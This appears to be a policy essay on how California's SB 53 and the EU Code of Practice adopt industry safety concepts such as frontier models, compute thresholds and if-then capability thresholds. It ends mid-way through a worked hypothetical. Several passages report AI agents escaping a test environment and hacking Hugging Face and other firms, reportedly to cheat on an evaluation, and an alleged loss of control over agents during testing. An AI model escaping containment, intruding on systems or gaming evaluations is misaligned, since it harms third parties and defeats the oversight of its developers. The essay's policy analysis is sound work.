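# Company Safety Concepts as Templates for AI Law

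## The company documents and the laws in question

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models rely heavily on terms and documents that AI companies and the research groups around them devised. "Frontier model", "capability threshold" and "system card" were established industry terms before legislators adopted them. The two main legal texts, both from 2025, are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), especially its chapter on safety and security.

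The company documents are mainly of two kinds, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework contains a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and which safeguards it will add if a model turns out to have them. ("Developer" here means a company that trains AI models, not one that only builds products on them.) Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. A system card is released with a particular model and reports the tests, the risks they revealed and the safeguards. Until 2025 developers wrote both kinds of document voluntarily and could change them at will.

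### Training, deployment and what outsiders can see

A general-purpose model is a single system that can draft a contract, repair a computer program and summarise a chemistry paper, because it was trained on a very broad collection of data rather than on examples of one task. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, uses the older research term "foundation model" and defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

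To train such a model, a program runs through enormous numbers of examples and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Further training usually follows, such as fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the program adjusts the weights based on a score for success at a task. The developer doesn't program the resulting abilities by hand, so it has to test the model to find out what it can do. But it can estimate in advance how much arithmetic the training will take. Both laws use that amount, counted in single operations such as one addition or one multiplication, to determine which models they cover.

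Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, copy or modify it, or build it into other software. Giving the model to an outside tester does not count, nor does the developer's own use. A model can be dangerous before it is deployed. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation.

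A legislator can try the product after release and read what the developer chooses to publish, but the developer also has the unpublished test results, the versions without safeguards and the logs of what went wrong. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. These are one side's claims in a pending case. Developers can also lack important information about their own systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it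 days later.

This imbalance is the usual justification for letting developers write part of the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. The paper says SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the results.

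### The legal status of SB 53 and the Code

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a California statute, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties, above all the duty to publish a safety framework and comply with it, fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* puts their number at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is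 capped at $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model, but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is a binding EU regulation. The Act imposes duties on developers ("providers", in the Act's language) that place general-purpose models on the European market. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about what assessing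 and reducing these risks involves in practice. Independent experts drew up the Code to fill in the detail, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed it as an adequate means of demonstrating compliance. A developer can therefore show that it meets the Act by signing the Code and adhering to it. One that doesn't sign has the same duties and must prove compliance another way.

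The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign. The safety chapter concerns the few developers whose models carry systemic risk, so most of the companies on the Commission's list have little use for it. Even so, the European rules apply more broadly than California's, because their cut-off is a tenth of California's and they have no revenue test.

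The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December 2026, over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such conduct. California's attorney general has already sued over the Hugging Face attack, but the caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

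### Timeline

- January 2019: Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, present "Model Cards for Model Reporting", which proposes a short standard document to accompany a trained model.
- July 2023: Markus Anderljung and colleagues, a group drawn from companies, universities and policy institutes, publish "Frontier AI Regulation", an early case for treating "frontier" models as a class of their own.
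- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order that requires developers to report on models above 10^26 training operations.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what the later bill left out, including a mandatory ability to shut a model down and annual audits by independent assessors.
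- July 2025: On the 9th, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announces, SB 53 grows into a transparency law based on the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The European Commission publishes the Code the next day.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
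- July 2026: OpenAI's experimental models attack Hugging Face.
- August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers begin on the 2nd. Later in the month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, publicly asks California to extend it to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation.
- October 2026: AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws in place: California, New York and Illinois. Companies meanwhile begin to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Donald Trump has set out, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
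- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports.
- 7 December 2026: California lawmakers introduce bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The shutdown idea had been in SB 1047.

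### Four kinds of borrowing

To say that a law "borrowed from industry" can mean quite different things, and they don't all matter equally.

A legislature can borrow a company's term without adopting its meaning. The clearest example is "frontier," which is in the title of California's SB 53 and is the basis of its main definitions. The statute defines the word in its own way, by the number of operations used to train a model. The AI Act covers much the same models without using the word.

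A legislature may borrow a type of document that companies already use. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the report can be part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card". A developer that already issued system cards could keep its format and check that the cards contained the required items.

Laws also borrow numerical thresholds. Brookings observes that California's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in the 2023 executive order. The immediate source was another government, so the borrowed number is weak evidence of company influence until someone has traced where the order got it.

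Borrowing goes furthest when the law borrows content, requiring a rule to exist but leaving the company to write it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but sets no threshold itself. Once the developer has published its framework, failure to comply with it is a violation that the attorney general can take to court. Two competitors can therefore have different obligations under the same clause, with more required of the one that promised more.

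A single provision can combine several of these. SB 53's "frontier AI framework" takes a word, a document type and, because the company must comply with its own framework, whatever content the company has put in. The legislature keeps control over a word or a number, which it can change by amendment without the companies' help, but when it adopts a company's content, it hands the decision to the company.

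### Management-based regulation and cognitive capture

Scholars of regulation call laws that work in this last way management-based regulation. Such laws require a firm to plan for a risk but let the firm decide what the plan contains. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the standard account in 2003, contrasting this approach with rules that prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, and rules that prescribe a result, such as an emissions limit. Food safety is a common example. American regulators require meat processors to identify the points where contamination could occur and to write and follow their own plan for controlling them. The approach suits industries where firms differ widely and the regulator knows less than they do. Its weakness is that a firm can produce a plan that meets the formal requirements but changes little in practice.

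SB 53 fits the description closely. It lists ten subjects that a framework must address but mostly lets the developer decide what to say about them. The Code is more prescriptive. According to CSET, every developer covered by the safety chapter must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance.

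AI companies had supplied much of the plan's form, and some of its categories, before the law arrived, whereas food regulators did not take the idea of a hazard from the meat industry. California's legislature acknowledged the companies' role in the findings that open SB 53. It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The legislature thus treated existing practice as basically sound but in need of wider, firmer application. It may be right, but a legislature under cognitive capture would be expected to reason the same way.

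Cognitive capture occurs when a regulator adopts the regulated industry's way of seeing a problem without being bribed or pressured. The economist Willem Buiter used the idea in 2008 to criticise the Federal Reserve, which he thought had absorbed Wall Street's outlook. Captured officials act in good faith and may regulate strictly, but they don't see the risks that the industry tends to overlook. A law's resemblance to a company policy doesn't prove cognitive capture, because sensible reliance on experts would produce the same resemblance. Better evidence would be a serious risk that the law leaves out because the companies' concepts left it out.

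The Hugging Face attack may be such a case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. This gap could have arisen in at least two ways. The legislature may have inherited an idea of danger too narrow for the event, or it may have accepted a narrower bill to secure the governor's signature after the veto of SB 1047, which would be ordinary politics rather than capture. The central question is whether lawmakers who adopted the developers' concepts gained expertise they could not have produced themselves or also adopted the developers' blind spots. Answering it mostly requires telling such explanations apart for each concept.

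## "Frontier model": from research label to legal category

Until 2023 "frontier AI" meant little more than AI research at the leading edge. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a short history of the phrase based on news and journal databases, dates the first clear uses to 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese sources. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported the science minister Wan Gang's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". In April *CIO Magazine* described China as ahead in frontier research "such as deep learning". The earliest journal articles in the search, from 2019, also had Chinese authors and dealt with medicine and finance. These writers used "frontier" as an ordinary adjective for advanced work, without referring to a distinct class of models or warning of danger.

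The narrower sense came from an overlapping group of researchers in 2023. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) "loosely" defined the frontier as models that were both close to or beyond the ability of the best existing models and different from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They reasoned that a more capable model can do harm in more ways and that researchers understand a novel one less well. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act kept the novelty condition.

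In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* as "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon or evading human control through deception. They chose "could" deliberately because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They didn't think any model then in use had reached that point.

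"Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for treating frontier models separately. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly. The paper argues that self-regulation would not be enough, and proposes safety standards, registration and reporting to government, and enforcement, possibly through licences. SB 53 adopted the reporting requirement but not the licences. The paper also warns that rules drawing on private-sector expertise, as its own proposals do, may end up favouring industry.

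### Who coined the term

Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the British government had let industry set the agenda for its AI safety summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, whose authors came mostly from outside OpenAI.

Stilgoe's claim is wrong about the words themselves, which were in print five years earlier. It is harder to say who gave them their sense of danger. Four of the July paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor, and OpenAI published it on its website. But its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the May paper had more authors from Google DeepMind than from any other organisation. The fairest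 description of the danger sense is joint work between company staff and policy researchers who often wrote together.

The term then spread quickly. On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. By September Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to Making Science Public, the government's announcement reflected the definition in a July blog post by Anderljung and two co-authors. The announcement and the post share twenty consecutive words, so in this case at least the borrowing is clear, though the source was a research institute's blog rather than a company document.

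### Danger, relative position and computation

The Forum defined frontier models by relative ability rather than by danger. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement describes them as large, versatile models whose abilities go beyond those of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, including those of the founding members. A later British version, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* adopts, fixes this by covering models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones.

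SB 53 uses neither test. It counts the operations used in training.

| Basis of the definition | A model qualifies if | How to find out | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger (2023 paper) | it could severely threaten public safety | tests, plus judgement about likely harm | mostly after training |
| Relative position (the Forum) | it is ahead of the best existing models | comparison with rivals' models | after training, and only until rivals catch up |
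| Computation (SB 53) | it is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | arithmetic | before training |

Defining frontier models by their position relative to other models, rather than by danger, removes the need to prove that a model is dangerous before regulating it, which is why some of the July paper's authors preferred this approach. But the definition loses the purpose of the rule, because a model can lead the field and be harmless, and a dangerous model doesn't become safe when a competitor overtakes it. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* adds that models behind the frontier will probably be available to more people, and to a wider variety of people.

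Defining a "frontier model" by computation instead of its position relative to other models makes the test simple but removes the comparison. An operation count measures how much computation went into training a model, not how capable it is. The threshold also stays fixed while the leading models improve, so a model can remain a "frontier model" in Californian law long after it has become ordinary.

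The AI Act stays closer to the research meaning of "frontier model" than California's law, which defines the term by a compute threshold. The Act's category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that a model has them. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

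Two related terms describe a model's breadth rather than how it ranks against other models. "Foundation model", which Stanford researchers introduced in 2021, refers to how developers build and reuse a model, while "general-purpose AI", the European term, refers to the range of things it can do. In practice the two terms cover much the same systems, and frontier models are among the most capable foundation models. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" to keep readers from confusing their narrower class with the one in the draft AI Act.

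They also doubted that "broad data" and "wide range of tasks", the usual tests for a foundation model, were precise enough for a statute. California used both phrases anyway in SB 53. Its three-part test for a foundation model closely follows a definition that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and that the final AI Act dropped in favour of "general-purpose AI model", so this part of SB 53 derives from earlier legislative text rather than from company policy. In November 2026, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reported that "frontier AI" still had no single agreed definition.

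### Why computation became the proxy

The July paper acknowledged that its definition of "frontier model", based on dangerous capabilities, was too imprecise for regulation. An appendix set out what a legal definition would need. Above all, a developer should be able to tell before training a model whether the rules will apply to it. That rules out any test based on the finished model's behaviour, because nobody has a rigorous way to predict which dangerous abilities a model will have.

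Computation passes the test because developers plan and budget for it. It also roughly tracks a model's ability. Research on "scaling laws" has found that models trained with more computation get predictably better at their training task, such as guessing the next word of a text. Computation is a weaker predictor of any particular skill, and some skills improve suddenly. By one estimate, 10^26 operations would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone, so a company that crosses the line can probably afford to comply.

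Everyone involved seems to have understood that the compute count does not measure danger. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes compute thresholds as "an initial filter", after which the developer must do a proper risk assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the expert group that Newsom convened, similarly treats a threshold as a pragmatic compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

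The same appendix introduces the figure 10^26 with "for example". Three months later, President Biden's executive order used it, worded as "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". In 2024, SB 1047 used the figure together with a training cost of more than $100 million. SB 53 adopted the figure in 2025, with almost the same wording as the order. By then, President Trump had revoked the order that had made the figure standard.

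This sequence makes it plausible that the order's drafters took the number from a paper with company co-authors, but doesn't prove it. Several people could have independently chosen a round power of ten just above the largest known model. One definition in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* implies that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The American threshold was therefore above every well-known model of its day and would apply to the next generation. The European threshold, 10^25, was just below GPT-4 and applied to the leading models already on the market.

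California's SB 53 omits the executive order's second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A specialised biology model would probably also fail the law's test of generality. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded narrow models because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. SB 53 keeps the exclusion without adding such rules. Anderljung and colleagues did recognise the risk, citing a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates when researchers asked it for toxic molecules.

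### A worked example

Engineers estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments it processes in training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

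Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This total is 4% below California's threshold, so the model falls outside SB 53, though the total is almost ten times the European threshold. If the developer then adds reinforcement learning that takes 5 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and the model is covered, because the statute, in the text that AGORA reproduces, adds "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original run. A developer that plans the extra training from the start is covered from the start, since the definition of a frontier developer includes computing power that the developer "intends to use".

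When the total is this close to the limit, the counting method matters. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates practice attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, which takes about six. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 5 × 10^24 operations cover roughly 1.6 trillion tokens of practice. If a developer counted only the learning step, reinforcement learning would add 3.75 × 10^24 operations and the total would be 9.975 × 10^25, just under the limit. The statute's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both steps, but the text isn't explicit.

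A harder problem arises if one company releases the original model openly, another adds the reinforcement learning, and only their combined computing power passes 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used enough. On that reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, so there is nobody to hold responsible. A court might avoid this by attributing the original training run to the second company. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested minimal rules for the open release of models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold, but SB 53 has no such rules.

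### Hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, often on text the large model has written. Training a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about 1% of the threshold in California's SB 53, yet the model may have much of the large model's skill. SB 53's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation, and a new set of weights is hard to describe as a modification of the old one. The small model would therefore need no transparency report, even if its developer must publish one for the large model.

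The AI Act's recitals also include the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote all 10 trillion tokens, that would add 8 × 10^24 operations. The total, 9.2 × 10^24, would still be slightly below the European threshold, so the model would be covered only if the Commission designated it individually.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, better training methods and new architectures can all raise a model's abilities without more computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 a little over two years later. A model trained that efficiently would fall below SB 53's threshold, so the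 law would not cover it however dangerous it was. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

A developer might spend more than 10^26 operations on a general model that turns out to be mediocre, or that has no skill in biology or hacking. SB 53 has no procedure for exempting such a model, but the burden is modest even for a large developer, which has to apply its framework and may well conclude that the risk is low. Some unnecessary paperwork is a smaller problem than wrongly excluding a model, because California may then learn nothing about it. This favours a threshold below 10^26 operations, unless the paperwork would fall on many small firms.

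### Which way the number should move

Legislators will eventually have to revise a fixed number. The Institute for Law & AI cites the precedent of American export controls, which in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government had to update that figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers caught up.

The danger definition and the relative definition also call for opposite revisions to the threshold for AI models. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models should fall over time, because the same amount of computation produces more capable models than it used to. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower it automatically. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models should rise as more developers pass it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)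 assumes such a rise, describing the 10^26 threshold as "intended to rise over time" so that it affects few systems.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also had the leading models in mind. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that only a handful of models may have exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations when the AI Act passed, but that estimates suggest hundreds will within a few years. Duties designed for developers like OpenAI and Google would then apply to companies with far fewer staff and much less dangerous models. The chairs urge the Commission to raise the threshold, make the presumption easier to contest, or consider measures other than computation, including capability.

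By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider federal and international thresholds, how simple the test is, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department can only recommend, so any change to the definitions needs a new statute.

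California chose a definition that moves with the most advanced models, since the department's review must keep "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must also assess recent evidence relevant to the act's purposes, but the listed factors do not include whether models below the threshold have become dangerous. The department is therefore more likely to recommend a higher threshold than a lower one, even though the computation needed for any given dangerous ability is falling. Of all the definition's features, this is the most likely to be a blind spot inherited from company safety concepts. However, the legislature described the risk in its own findings and deliberately postponed dealing with it.

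### The case against the word

Gina Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) objects to the term "frontier AI" itself, arguing that it feeds hype and draws attention away from the harm large models already do and towards hypothetical catastrophes. She also sees a colonial attitude in the term. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) makes a similar point from American history, in which people used the idea of a frontier to justify seizing and exploiting land.

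Defenders of a narrow category usually argue that it spares small firms, universities and start-ups from duties that they would struggle to meet but a company like Google can absorb. SB 53's findings give this as a reason for focusing on the most advanced systems, and the July 2023 paper had called for a clear exemption below 10^26 operations for the same purpose.

This is a good defence of a narrow law, but it doesn't address the objection to the word "frontier". SB 1047 used the same 10^26 figure for a "covered model", and California could put that phrase into SB 53 without changing any company's duties. Helfrich's argument is stronger as a criticism of what governments choose to work on. Britain's taskforce was first named after a broad class of models, then renamed after a class that its announcement defined by severe threats to public safety. Stilgoe complained about this kind of shift.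 The evidence of diverted attention is weaker in California, where Newsom signed a separate law on companion chatbots two weeks after signing SB 53. That law deals with harm to people who already use the chatbots.

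## Capability thresholds and risk tiers

Training computation determines which developers the two laws cover. A covered developer's duties then depend largely on what its model can do. Both laws base these duties on a rule that companies had already written for themselves: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place before the company releases the model, uses it widely in-house or trains it further.

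When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy, it described the original as a set of these "if-then" commitments. They appeal because a company can promise costly safeguards before anyone knows when, or whether, a model will need them. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on the rule, because sceptics expect never to have to implement the safeguards.

### From a test to a decision

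OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by identifying how a model could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It uses this to set a threshold, the ability at which the harm would become meaningfully more likely. Testing for that ability directly is often slow and expensive, so staff run automated tests of something close to it and decide in advance which score counts as a warning. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals.

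The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts, before it advises the company's leadership. The leadership then decides. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than on a warning score alone. It treats any single test as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get better results from the same model.

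### Three companies' versions

OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

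Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level had a list of required controls. Anthropic dropped this structure for future models in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) because it had found such lists "overly rigid". "ASL-3" now describes only protections that the company already has.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, pairs each dangerous ability with two sets of measures, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for what every frontier developer should do. The second set usually calls for "a strong argument" that a particular catastrophe has not become more likely. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the second set by itself, reasoning that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

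This changes the "then" half of the rule. Anthropic commits to a delay only for its most capable models, and only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has to catch up. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it may also pause whenever it sees fit. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up with development. OpenAI has a competitor clause too, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

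Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines them as levels at which, without countermeasures, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. "Early warning" tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches such a level. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is manageable, before releasing the model. For abilities that could speed up AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

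The three companies' thresholds for help with biological weapons look much alike:

| Developer | The model crosses the line if it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters, access controls and security against theft |
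| OpenAI (High) | gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Google DeepMind | gives actors with few or moderate resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | a safety case before release, plus security against theft |

None of these threshold definitions contains a number. Words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" leave much to the judgment of the company, which interprets the test results itself. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

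### Ability, risk and safeguards

Discussions of these policies often conflate three things. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do. A risk threshold concerns the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. A safeguard standard states how well the protections must work.

A capability threshold and a risk threshold can lead to different decisions about the same model, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose amateurs have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carrying out a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, for an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. A model that makes them 2.5 times as likely to succeed raises the toll to 25, an increase of 15. If filters keep nine out of ten would-be attackers from getting the model's help, the increase shrinks to 1.5. The model crosses a capability threshold of "twice as likely" with or without filters, because its capabilities are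 the same. Under a risk threshold of two extra deaths a year, it could be released only with the filters. A company could also adopt a safeguard standard, such as a rule that filters must stop nine attempts in ten, without calculating any deaths.

The companies have written most about capability thresholds, and their safeguard standards are looser. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" because it doesn't indicate how much assurance would be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes the lack of quantitative risk thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI name the capabilities that would worry them, but not the probability of disaster they would accept.

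Developers reply that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities. There is no series of past AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate them, and they depend on how many people want to carry out an attack. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail even which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

But OpenAI already makes estimates of this kind. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the Code, says that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework's rules for accepting risk refer to "acceptable levels" without specifying them. OpenAI's practice makes it harder to argue that such estimates are impossible, but it doesn't refute the reply, because a rough estimate can be good enough for ranking dangers and still too uncertain to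 base legal penalties on.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems the best use of unreliable risk estimates. A company would at least have to explain why it set a capability threshold at one level and not another.

### The wording in SB 53 and the Code

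Section 22757.12(a)(2) of SB 53 covers the "if" part of an if-then rule. It requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds "may include" several tiers but don't have to. The next paragraph of the statute covers the "then" part and requires the developer to describe how it applies mitigations based on the results of those assessments. California thus requires the if-then form but lets the company choose both the thresholds and the mitigations. The wording doesn't require a threshold to be measurable, so a company can use a phrase such as "significantly helps" to define one.

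Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the developer to set measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that the scale can't stop at the current model's level. The developer may also use estimates of risk to define them. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that method, and add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risk acceptable. If it hasn't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again.

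Neither text fixes the level of ability or supplies the missing risk threshold. Still, the Code requires more than companies had been doing. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The Code, published three months later, made harmful manipulation one of its four named risks, for which developers must use tiers rather than another criterion. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it states only that OpenAI's approach "remains exploratory". The published document is a summary, so the full version that the EU AI Office receives may contain more. If it doesn't, OpenAI falls short of Measure 4.1.

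### A hypothetical case

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code. Its framework says that if a model makes novices at least three times as likely to complete a certain step towards a biological weapon, the company won't release it without special filters and identity checks. To test a new model, the company gives 200 novices a harmless version of the task. Half have only internet access, and the other half also have the model. Ten in the first group succeed and 25 in the second, so the model makes success 2.5 times as likely.

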